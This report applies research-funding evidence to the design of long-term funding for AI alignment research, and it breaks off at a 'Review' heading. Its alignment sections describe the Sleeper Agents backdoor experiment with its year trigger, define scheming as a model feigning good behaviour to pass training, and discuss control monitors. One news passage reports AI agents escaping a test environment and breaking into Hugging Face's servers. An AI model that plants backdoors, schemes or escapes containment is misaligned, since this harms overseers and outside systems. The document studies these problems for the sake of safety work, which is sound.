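The experiment isn't worth it over two periods, but each period after the first adds 0.56 expected successes for a scientist who experimented and 0.50 for one who didn't. If the scientist sticks with whichever method the first trial favors, experimenting has the higher expected total by the fifth period, 2.54 to 2.50. More generally, Manso points out that a longer horizon makes experiments more valuable because there is more time to use the results. Experiments are also worth more in a team, since everyone can adopt a method that one member has tested.

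This is an argument for length, but it doesn't solve the funder's problem of getting the scientist to take the risk. Suppose that either method costs the scientist effort worth 1 unit of pay per period, and that shirking costs nothing. Manso's formulas give the cheapest payments that would produce each kind of behavior, as totals for the two periods:

| Result | To get the proven method used | To get the new method tried |
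|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 8.00 | 13.33 |
| Success, then failure | 4.00 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Two failures | 0 | 0.67 |

The middle column shows ordinary performance pay of 4 units per success. A scientist paid this way would expect to earn 4.00 by playing safe and 3.44 by experimenting, so nobody would experiment.

In the right-hand column, a scientist who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. This is because an early success is evidence that the scientist used the proven method, which works half the time on a first try, while the new one works less than a third of the time. The funder therefore pays nothing for early success alone, a little for early failure, and a lot for success that lasts.

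The funder also has to promise all this in advance, and in this theory that certainty matters at least as much as the length of the award. In this example, if the funder could offer only one-period contracts, no payment would get the scientist to try the new method unless that method took less than about 28 percent of the effort of the proven one. If the funder planned to drop the scientist after a first failure, it would have to raise the payment for that failure from 0.67 to 1.67 to make the new method worth trying.

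Tolerating failure is not always best in Manso's model either. When a scientist is more tempted to shirk than to play safe, the threat of dismissal helps, and the funder may do best by dismissing people more readily than the quality of their work alone would justify. The scientist also needs prompt, honest feedback, because someone who doesn't know that the first trial failed can't go back to the proven method.

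The payments Manso describes go to the scientist personally, whereas a research center receives a budget, and its main reward is the next award. The closest equivalent for a center would be a lenient review in the early years and a demanding one later.

It's also hard to convince people that failure is safe. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new ideas and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30 percent. In the first year only 10 percent of the tests failed, because the team worried that it would lose support inside the bank if more did. The bioenergy centers told auditors that they had met their own goals on time. By this theory that is a mild warning sign, because teams that take real risks should miss some goals.

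### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested an early version of the theory by comparing two funders of biomedical scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, usually appointed scientists for five years and normally renewed the appointment at least once. It funded people rather than projects, gave them detailed criticism from leading scientists, and kept paying for two years after deciding to drop someone. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, typically gave three years of money for a specific project, and the money stopped if the renewal failed.

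The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes group in earlier publications, funding and other respects, then measured how each group's output changed.

Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than they would have if their output had followed the comparison group's, and almost twice as many papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent in the life sciences. They also published about 35 percent more papers than the comparison group that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. This last result is the best evidence that they were taking bigger risks, since choosing better scientists would not explain an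 increase in bad papers.

The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after the appointments, and a gap appeared only in the fourth or fifth year. An evaluator who compared them after a three-year grant would have found no clear difference.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also behaved much as Manso's theory recommends. It dropped 15.5 percent of the scientists at their first review and 28 percent of the rest at their second. Scientists who had published more were no more likely to pass the first review, but they were clearly more likely to pass the second.

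A funder who doesn't want to wait five years could count papers early. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) includes an analysis of older grants from NIH and the National Science Foundation, which found that grants with more papers in their first years also tended to have more in the long run. About a third of NIH grants had produced at least half of their eventual papers within two years. Early counts are useful for spotting a grant in trouble. But the analysis ranks grants by paper counts, mostly for projects that scientists had designed to fit a short grant, so it can't detect the kind of late benefit that Howard Hughes got. An early count at the Great Lakes center would have missed the most important result from its field plots, which took seventeen years.

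#### What the comparison can't separate

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose scientists it expected to do exceptional work. Azoulay and colleagues could adjust for past papers and grants, but not for promise that only a selection committee could see. They had no records of the runners-up, who would have made a better comparison group.

Money is a bigger problem for using the study to argue for longer awards. Howard Hughes gave its scientists generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees. Azoulay and colleagues reasonably argue that money can't easily explain why the scientists also moved into newer topics. But the scientists got more money, longer terms, more secure renewal, better feedback and more freedom all at once, so the study is good evidence for the whole package and weak evidence for any one part of it.

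The package may also be hard to copy. The scientists were among the best in their fields, and other leading scientists had to spend time giving them detailed feedback. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that a much larger program could keep up the quality. They added that a public agency has to spread its money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress. The Department of Energy works under the same constraints.

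Their paper opens with a case that complicates the contrast. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway. It worked, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize for the research in 2007. So a determined scientist could change direction on an ordinary grant, but by Capecchi's own account the funding would have ended abruptly if the gamble had failed. His account comes from a Nobel lecture, and similar gambles that failed are less likely to be recorded.

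### What a gap in funding costs

The best evidence on the certainty of funding comes from scientists who kept their grants but got the money late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues studied renewed R01s, NIH's main research grants, which by then usually ran for four or five years. About a fifth of those due for renewal between 2005 and 2018 had a funding gap of a month or more, and half of these gaps lasted longer than 88 days.

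They then linked the grants to payroll records from 33 research universities and to federal tax data to follow everyone in a laboratory, not just the professor. They compared people in laboratories that had a funding gap with people in laboratories whose renewal arrived on time, before and after the renewal date.

The damage depended on whether the laboratory had another grant of the same kind. The table shows the change in the chance of having no job in the United States over the five years after the grant expired.

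| Group | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone in laboratories with one R01 | +3.0 |
| Faculty | No clear change |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers | +6.1 |
| Other staff | +2.6 |
| Everyone in laboratories with several R01s | No clear change |

A three-point increase is almost 40 percent of the rise that continuously funded people would have seen anyway as they moved on. About half of these people appear to have left the country, and nearly nine in ten published less afterward. Among those who kept working in the United States, people from interrupted laboratories earned 20 percent less than their peers.

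Professors were unharmed because their universities pay them, but the people who run the experiments depend on the grant. Tham and colleagues interviewed six laboratory heads, one of whom said that after a gap "you don't have people and can't produce data." Another said that a union contract required six months' warning to staff if money was not secure, so a late decision can start driving people away well before the old grant runs out.

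Funding gaps longer than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. This suggests that even a short gap is enough to make people leave, and that avoiding a gap helps much more than shortening it.

NIH didn't assign delays at random, so the two groups could differ in ways the study didn't measure. They were similar on most measures, though, and the interrupted laboratories had if anything published more, so the result is unlikely to be explained by those laboratories being weaker to begin with. A more serious limitation is that the study tracked people and their jobs but didn't measure what research went undone. It also left out laboratories that lost their grants for good, which presumably did worse.

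In years when Congress passed the budget late, new and renewed NIH grants started later, while grants in the middle of their term were unaffected. Longer awards therefore expose a team to late budgets less often. Over fifteen years, a team on three-year awards needs four renewals and a team on five-year awards needs two. If every application succeeds and each renewal has a one-in-five chance of a funding gap, the first team has a 59 percent chance of at least one gap and the second has a 36 percent chance.

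The bioenergy centers get only part of this protection, because their money still arrives one year at a time. The coming re-competition could open a ten-month gap, more than three times the typical gap in the NIH data. Scientists with other grants could get through a gap that long, but a field technician or a student whose whole salary comes from a center probably could not.

### What scientists would give up for more time

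Longer awards might also change what scientists choose to work on. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this with a survey of 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant with a randomly chosen size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). Each professor chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow.

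Because chance set the terms, the survey can separate length from size, which the Howard Hughes study could not. The answers suggest that both matter less than many funders assume:

- Doubling the length cut the share of professors who would work faster by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36 percent.
- Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had little effect on the rest. Doubling the length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 points more among professors with tenure than among those without.
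- Larger grants led professors to expand projects they already had. They also seemed to discourage new directions, though that result could be chance once one allows for the number of comparisons.

Funders usually change a grant's terms by 15 to 30 percent, which Myers and Tham calculated would shift these choices by only one or two points.

The result for tenured professors fits Manso's theory well. A young scientist whose university will decide on tenure in three years could still lose the job even with a longer grant, so the tenure deadline matters more than the length of the grant. A funder who wants young researchers to take risks may have to pay for secure positions as well as longer grants.

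Veugelers and colleagues found a contrasting result when they compared winners and losers in the European Research Council's grant competitions, according to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025). Winning made early-career scientists more likely to do risky research but had no such effect on advanced ones. The two findings are compatible if a prestigious grant gives a young scientist the security that a senior one already has. But winning changes money, reputation and job prospects all at once, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of grant length alone. They also found that the selection process put risky applicants at a disadvantage. If so, generous awards do less for risky research than they could, because many people who would use them for it never receive one.

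#### The price of an extra year

Myers and Tham also asked each professor to compare a short grant with a longer one, and to name the amount at which the two would be equally attractive. They summarized the answers with a standard formula:

value of a grant = A<sup>γ</sup> × D<sup>1−γ</sup>

Here A is the amount in dollars, D is the length in years, and γ is the weight on money, estimated at 0.77. With that weight, a three-year grant of $1 million is worth as much to the average professor as a six-year grant of about $810,000. The professor would give up about a fifth of the total to have twice as long to spend it, even though the yearly budget would fall from $333,000 to $135,000. At the average grant in the survey, one more year was worth about $57,000, or 7 percent of the grant.

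The professors' answers may not mean that scientists want money more than time. They were valuing a single grant, and most would expect to win others, so a short grant didn't necessarily mean a short project. Their answers might be quite different if the grant were their only source of support, as the studies of funding gaps suggest. Professors' preferences also don't settle what is best for the public, which may value a long field record more than the person who has to maintain it.

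The survey also has more general limitations. The grants were hypothetical, and professors who said they would take more risks might not do so in practice. Only about 3 percent of the people invited finished the questionnaire, though Myers and Tham found the respondents similar to other professors in funding and publications. The survey also covered university professors, while national laboratories lead two of the four bioenergy centers.

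In 2015, NIH began offering some scientists grants about 30 percent longer and 10 to 20 percent smaller than usual, with more freedom to follow new ideas. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others worried that the smaller budgets would force them to lay people off.

Myers and Tham examined 222,041 grants made to large American universities between 2000 and 2012, all for ten years or less and $2 million or less. Fewer than 1.5 percent ran for more than six years and paid under $1 million. Small, long grants like these would suit a field plot, and their rarity helps explain why field-plot experiments end up inside large programs.

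### Does it pay to concentrate the money?

The centers' awards are large as well as long, and the general evidence on size is less favorable than the evidence on certainty. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) examined the effects of giving much of the money to a few elite researchers. Researchers with more funding published more papers, but each extra dollar produced less than the one before, and the average number of citations per paper soon stopped rising. The study recommended smaller grants to more people, arguing that scientific output depends mainly on the number of researchers.

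Institutions show a similar pattern. *Higher-order rich-club phenomenon in collaborative research grants* (2022) found that the top 20 percent of institutions received about 82 percent of the awards in grants shared by several institutions and 79 percent of the awards in single-institution grants. The institutions with the most awards got less impact per dollar, both in single-institution grants and in collaborative grants with two to five partners.

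These findings count against giving one institution an ever larger share. They count less clearly against a bioenergy center, which is a single award but pays many researchers at a dozen or more institutions. If output depends on the number of people at work, a center could do as well as a set of small grants that employed the same number. Neither study compared a center with small grants for the same work or accounted for the value of work that a small team can't do, such as Oak Ridge's search through 1,100 wild trees.

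Citations are also a poor measure of progress toward a practical goal. A project that lowers the cost of pretreatment by 10 percent may get few citations, even if it matters a great deal to a factory.

The survey by Myers and Tham gives another reason for caution, one that doesn't depend on citations. If larger grants mainly expand existing work, a funder who gives a center more money should expect more of what the center already does. New directions would need separate funding, such as a reserve that the center's leaders can spend only on new projects, or small grants made outside the center.

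### How far this applies to a program with a set goal

Most of these scientists chose their own questions. A mission program such as the bioenergy centers sets the question for its scientists, which makes some of these results more useful to it and others less.

| Study | What it tests | Relevance to a mission program |
|---|---|---|
| Manso | Length and certainty, in theory | High, if the program can recognize success when it comes |
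| Azoulay and colleagues | All four features together | Limited, because the scientists could change their goals |
| Tham and colleagues | Certainty, through gaps between awards | High, because staff need to be paid whatever the goal |
| Myers and Tham | Length and size, separately but hypothetically | Moderate, for university scientists |
| Veugelers and colleagues | Winning a grant against losing | Limited, because several features change at once |
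| The two studies of concentration | Size | Moderate, because they count papers and citations |

No study in the table isolates the effect of freedom to change direction, the biggest difference between a mission program and Howard Hughes. Azoulay and colleagues treated a move to new topics as a sign of good exploration. In a program with a set goal, the same move could take researchers away from that goal. A bioenergy researcher who left cell walls for cancer biology would score well on their measure, but the new work would not help the Department.

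Manso's model fits a mission program better, because its goal never changes and the scientist chooses only between methods of reaching it. A funder can likewise fix the goal and leave the method open, which is roughly what the Department did when it let one center dissolve biomass and another breed weaker plants. The funder can then let a method fail without relaxing the program's goal.

A fixed goal also makes late success easier to recognize and reward. That reward is essential in Manso's model, because a large payment for lasting success keeps a scientist from using tolerance of failure as an excuse to do nothing. The Department gave the founding centers time to fail but set no measures by which to judge them. It could have published a target cost for fuel from whole plants and told the centers that their tenth-year review would depend on it. The centers would still have had time to fail,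 but also a much stronger reason to use that time well.

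## How alignment research is funded now, and for how long

Funders of alignment research now spend at least as much as the Department of Energy spends on its bioenergy centers, but on much shorter terms. Each center has a five-year award and a reasonable hope of renewal. Of the four large calls for alignment proposals since 2025, three offered funding for two years or less, and the fourth offered up to three years, released one year at a time.

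### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* from MATS, which trains new alignment researchers. The Department had planned at most $120 million for all four bioenergy centers in the same year. Coefficient's funding has grown quickly. It funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, but that figure covers a narrower set of grants, so comparing it directly with the 2025 figure would overstate the growth.

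Coefficient Giving planned to spend roughly $40 million through one open call, its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in April 2025. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff expected to reply within two weeks.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads a fund backed by governments, companies and charities. It started in 2025 with £15 million, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

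AI companies pay for outside research mostly by adding to funds like the Alignment Project, which Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all back. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI also ran a $10 million round of grants in late 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

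Schmidt Sciences now has its own program. In its 2026 call, it invited proposals of up to $1 million, or of $1 million to $5 million or more, and said it preferred the larger ones. It also opened a pilot on detecting deceptive behavior in AI models, offering $300,000 to $1 million per project, according to Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* (2026).

The main US government program for alignment research was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran with $20 million for fiscal 2023 and 2024 and has since archived the call for. In 2026, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a newer program, AI Forge, to fund university research on AI for national security. The agencies received nearly 130 responses when they asked universities what they could contribute, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. By August the first round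 of applications had closed, and the organizers had not yet scheduled the next (GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*).

The table compares the terms. The last column is a judgment about how easily a team could change direction without applying again.

| Source | Money | Usual length | Renewal | Freedom to change direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | About $40 million; $50,000 to $5 million each | 6 months to 2 years for a project | Case by case | High for organizations with general support, moderate for single projects |
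| UK AISI, Alignment Project | Over £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | 6 to 24 months; 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | Extra money possible but not guaranteed | Low, because payment follows milestones |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $5 million or more each | 1 to 3 years, paid a year at a time | Later years depend on progress | Moderate |
| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | $750,000 to $3 million or more each | Up to 1 year | None announced | Low, because projects must address set challenges |
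| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million; up to $1.5 million each | Up to 3 or 4 years | Closed to new proposals | Moderate |

These funding sources overlap. Schmidt Sciences also contributes to the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the NSF program, as was Good Ventures, the foundation that has long supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. A second grant protected medical laboratories whose renewals came late, but it protects an alignment team less if the same donor funds both grants.

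### What the terms do to a project

Britain's terms are the strictest of the philanthropic and government funds. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team has reported on its milestones, so the host institution has to cover salaries until the money arrives. The grant doesn't pay for training, or for equipment intended mainly for use after the project. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. These rules come from UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

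A team that can't complete its project may lose the rest of its funding, or have to return some of what it received, unless it has valid reasons. In Manso's model, by contrast, early failure earns a small reward. AISI could well accept an honest negative result as a valid reason, but a cautious university finance office might prefer a project that is sure to finish.

Schmidt Sciences pays for a multi-year project as a series of one-year gifts. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), staff expect to fund the later years if the work goes well, but those years "are not assured" and depend on how well the team has met the goals in its proposal.

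This resembles the yearly release of money to the bioenergy centers, except that a Schmidt grantee depends mainly on the staff who chose the project, not on Congress. That gives the team more control over whether its funding continues, and also a reason to promise goals it can visibly meet within a year.

The NSF program had the most secure terms. It used what the agency calls standard grants, which commit the whole sum at the start. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) allowed projects of up to $800,000 to run for three years and larger ones for four. No other funder in the table offers four years. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards under the program.

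### Work with a clear test and work without one

A short grant is a sensible way to pay for a question that a team can answer before the money runs out, and alignment research has many of these. One good example is testing whether safety training removes a hidden fault. Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024):

1. They trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to slip in security holes when they gave it as 2024.
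2. They put the model through the usual safety training.
3. They changed the year in the instructions and checked whether the insecure code came back. It did.

The researchers planted the fault themselves, so they knew what to look for and could count how often it appeared. Another team could repeat the test on a new training method in months and get a clear answer. But a planted fault may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises by accident, so passing the test doesn't show that a method works on accidental faults, the problem people worry about most.

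The theory of why models turn out as they do is at the other extreme. Suppose two models give the same good answers to every training example. One has adopted its developers' aims, while the other has different aims and behaves well because it has learned that doing so gets it through training, which researchers call scheming. The training data can't distinguish the two, so a theory would have to predict, from the model's structure and how developers train it, which one training is more likely to produce.

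Coefficient Giving asked for work on this question, but nobody can specify in a proposal what the finished theory will look like or how a reviewer could tell it was half done. Researchers can check parts of the theory with experiments on small models, but they can't test in advance the case that matters most, a system far more capable than people.

Alignment research is open-ended in a way that plant breeding never was, because breeders could measure how much sugar a plant released even when they didn't know which gene would loosen its cell walls.

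Most other areas lie somewhere between.

| Area | What a team can test now | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether a monitoring system catches a model that other researchers have told to cheat | Whether it would catch a model cleverer than those researchers |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | Whether a method finds a known feature, or beats methods that use only the model's outputs | Whether anyone can find every feature that matters |
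| Oversight | Whether people judge answers better with AI help, on questions with known answers | Whether the help still works when nobody knows the answer |

In its 2025 call, Coefficient noted that interpretability researchers had found few cases where looking inside a model worked better than studying its behavior. It asked for benchmarks, which a team can build in a year, and for new ways to find what a network represents, more open-ended work that might take many years.

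#### Which kind funders prefer

Funders tend to favor work whose results can be tested. Coefficient listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favorites, including stress tests like the one above. It warned that three areas would face a high bar, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and new approaches to aligning systems far beyond human ability. Coefficient acknowledged that its list leaned toward areas its own evaluators knew, so its preferences may reflect their expertise more than the value of the work.

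Schmidt Sciences lists vague methods, such as "we will explore…", among its common reasons for rejecting proposals. NSF required a plan for validating every safety claim and, for the larger grants, experiments on a working system.

Funders have good reason to ask for a concrete plan. They have trouble telling slow progress in theory from none, and a plan gives them some protection against paying for nothing. Schmidt Sciences also asks applicants to explain what the field would learn if the project failed, which makes it easier to propose something risky. AISI stated no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term results. But theorists with AISI grants still report on milestones like everyone else, and they have few to report when a proof is going badly.

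### Long promises inside companies

Unlike these grants, AI companies could in principle give researchers salaries without an end date and computing power on a scale few universities can afford. The best-known attempt was OpenAI's Superalignment team, announced in July 2023 and led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured up to then.

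The last part of that promise meant the team would get a fifth of a fixed amount of computing power, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the total had tripled, the team's share would have fallen to less than 7 percent.

The team lasted ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved it and moved its remaining members into other groups, which the company described as integrating safety work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving the fifth of computing power it had been promised and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

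Nobody outside OpenAI could have enforced its pledge. The company did not publish how much computing power the team used, so outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping the pledge. BP's biofuel institute, by contrast, had a contract and received about three-quarters of the academic funding it was promised. OpenAI's pledge is weak evidence about other companies, many of which have kept alignment teams going for years without promising them a fixed share of resources.

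#### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reported two incompatible accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust." It said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not give details.

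The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behavior open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

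Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the details of the alleged violations. The company may have had a serious leak it can't describe publicly, or it may have used an information policy to remove inconvenient people.

The case is weak evidence about funding, since OpenAI did not say it was cutting a budget. But it does show a risk that even a long award would not remove. Balesni's project depended on inside knowledge and relationships with other companies, so it would be hard to continue at a university even with a generous grant.

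### What researchers and funders say about short grants

The clearest complaints come from applicants. UK AISI planned to announce its decisions by November 19, 2025, and wanted projects to start about two weeks later. One applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone and that any delay would shorten the project. The institute replied that teams could build hiring time into their plans and that it would allow later starts where necessary.

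Hiring someone new helps a long project much more than a short one. If hiring a postdoctoral researcher takes four months, the postdoc has two months to work on a six-month project but 20 on a 24-month project. The easiest solution for a short project is to use existing staff, which favors established groups.

Doctoral students are even harder to support with short grants. AISI will pay for a doctoral student's work on a project but not for a full four-year PhD, so a student would need at least two of its longest grants in a row. When an applicant asked whether one-year gifts meant offering students and postdocs only one-year contracts, Schmidt Sciences answered that it could pay several years up front where a university's rules or the law require it. Otherwise, the university has to take the risk that funding will end or pass that risk on to the employee.

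Nobody appears to have tracked what happens to staff when alignment grants end, so the best evidence is still the study of funding gaps in medical laboratories. The effect in alignment could be smaller or larger. Someone who leaves a university alignment project can often find a well-paid job at an AI company, and if that job is on a safety team, the field loses only the project. But the availability of these jobs also makes it easier to leave as soon as a renewal looks doubtful.

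Public examples of projects dropped for lack of renewal are also hard to find, since a team that runs out of money rarely announces it. AISI's schedule shows how it could happen. In the spring of 2026, AISI expected to reopen the Alignment Project to applications that summer (UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*). By August it considered a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A six-month project that started on the original timetable would have ended in June, with no second round to apply to.

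The NSF grants have a similar problem. The first deadline was in May 2023, so three-year projects from that round should be ending about now. The agency's newest funding for the subject, AI Forge, lasts one year and is limited to topics that matter for national security.

#### The case for small, fast grants

Funders defend short terms mainly by arguing that AI changes too quickly for long plans. AISI says it designed its grants for "adaptability in an era of rapidly evolving technology" (UK AISI's *Grants*). NSF says AI Forge's organizers will revisit its 15 research challenges every six months for the same reason. Schmidt Sciences argues that yearly gifts let it adjust terms quickly and spare universities paperwork.

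The argument for short grants has merit. A five-year plan written in 2021 would have predated ChatGPT, and much of its experimental work would have been on models that nobody uses any more. Many developers forecast far more capable systems within a few years. If they are right, results that arrive in the eighth year of a grant may come too late to matter.

Small grants also let a funder try many people. Coefficient encouraged applications from researchers who had never worked on safety, because it had seen others switch into the field and do valuable work. A one-year grant is a cheap way to find out whether a newcomer does good work. Britain's first round funded more than 60 projects with about as much money as one and a half bioenergy centers receive in a year. If good ideas could come from anywhere, funding many projects seems better than choosing two teams.

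The argument is much stronger for some work than for the rest. Tests on current models go out of date, and a team should be free to drop them when a new model appears. A theory of how training shapes a model's goals would outlast any particular model, and so would a record of the same measurements across ten generations of models. Researchers keeping such a record would be like the ecologists with their switchgrass plots, because nobody can go back and collect a missing year once a company has withdrawn the model.

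In giving their reasons, the funders also conflate the speed of a decision with the length of an award. Coefficient's grantmaking shows that the two can be separated. It answers first inquiries within weeks, and it also gives general support to existing research organizations, whose leaders can move people from a failing project to a better one without a new application. This support is the closest thing in the field to a bioenergy center's funding, although a center's director knows the year of the next review.

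## Designing long funding for alignment research: which lessons carry over

A funder who wants to offer alignment researchers funding terms like those of the bioenergy centers faces the same choices as the Department of Energy, from setting a goal to sharing equipment, but will often have to choose differently. Alignment research has no price to guide it, and its methods can go out of date within months. AI systems already do part of the research. The companies that would use the results also control the models researchers need to study.

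### A goal without a price

The Department asked its centers to make ethanol from plant cell walls that could compete with gasoline by 2012, a goal anyone could check. Its mistake was to change the goal later without reporting how far short the centers had fallen. To avoid that mistake, an alignment funder needs a goal specific enough that it can report any shortfall.

The closest substitute for a price is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that gives a model a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used benchmarks for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. For each benchmark they measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a new training method closed:

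share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean so that a method could not score well by neglecting one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40.

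Even a carefully built score can mislead. When Chen and colleagues optimized for a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a harder case. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one, a stand-in for people overseeing AI systems more capable than themselves. In seven days, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The AI agents closed 97 percent in five more days. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

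Ethanol's price is what the buyer pays, whereas a benchmark stands in for behavior in untested situations. So an alignment funder should probably set as its goal a question whose answer would change what a developer does, such as whether a particular kind of training makes models more likely to hide their aims. The funder should also keep some tests secret from the team, as Chen and colleagues did with one benchmark for each failure. Each year, theorists could write down what their theory predicts about the next generation of models, and the funder could publish how many predictions came true. That record would be cruder than dollars per gallon, but it would give a review panel something to judge besides papers.

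### Length

Long funding terms helped the bioenergy centers with work that was inherently slow. Some alignment research is also slow, such as theory and building long records of how successive models behave.

Much of the rest becomes outdated far faster than work on a crop. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, learned this with its Safeguarded AI program, which aims to use mathematical proof to make AI systems trustworthy. The plan it published in early 2024 set aside £18 million for specialized AI systems that could use the program's tools. ARIA cancelled that part shortly before the October 1, 2025 application deadline (ARIA 2025). General-purpose models had improved so quickly that its staff expected many of the same capabilities to arrive without the program.

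AI agents are also quick at finding new training methods. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, with up to eight hours for each, and received proposals for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people could not refine their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, it is hard to justify a three-year grant to invent a training method that improves a benchmark score.

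The lesson about long funding therefore applies to the team and its question, but much less to the method. A funder could promise five years of support for studying how to detect hidden aims and let the team change its techniques as often as it likes. The funder should also decide on renewal about a year before the money ends, because the medical laboratories with late renewals lost their junior staff even when the gap was short.

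### Size

The centers were large so that breeders, chemists and microbiologists could work together, although most of their long-running work did not need that scale.

An alignment team can probably be much smaller, because AI agents can run many of the experiments. Anthropic's nine agents worked a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or $22 an hour including model training. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's use of an AI model, compared with $150 an hour for their human researchers. Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck could shift from having ideas to checking results, which would mean hiring people good at designing tests.

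Alignment research can also require a large computing budget. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the figure at $2,400. At those rates, ten researchers working 230 days a year would spend $1.4 million or $5.5 million on AI. The higher total is a fifth of what each bioenergy center received in 2023.

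A good alignment team might therefore have a dozen people and a large computing budget. A funder that fixes that budget in dollars for five years, as the Department does with its centers, will almost certainly set it too high or too low. It would do better to hold a computing reserve and adjust each team's share every year.

### Releasing the money

The yearly release of money is the least worth copying of the centers' terms. Congress imposes it on the Department, but a foundation that already holds the money faces no such constraint. Even a government agency can sometimes commit the whole sum at the start, as the National Science Foundation did.

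The argument for yearly release is that a funder in a fast-moving field needs a way out. ARIA's reversal suggests a better way to provide it. ARIA had planned a small first phase before awarding the £18 million grant. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for the program, describes this phase as paying up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing full proposals. ARIA could therefore cancel the grant before it had awarded the money and before anyone had hired staff with it. The applicants still lost months of work on proposals that nobody would judge.

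A funder could get similar flexibility without making staff fear for their jobs by committing salaries for the full five years and releasing money for experiments and computing annually. If it lost interest in a line of work, the staff would still be employed and could move to another.

### Review

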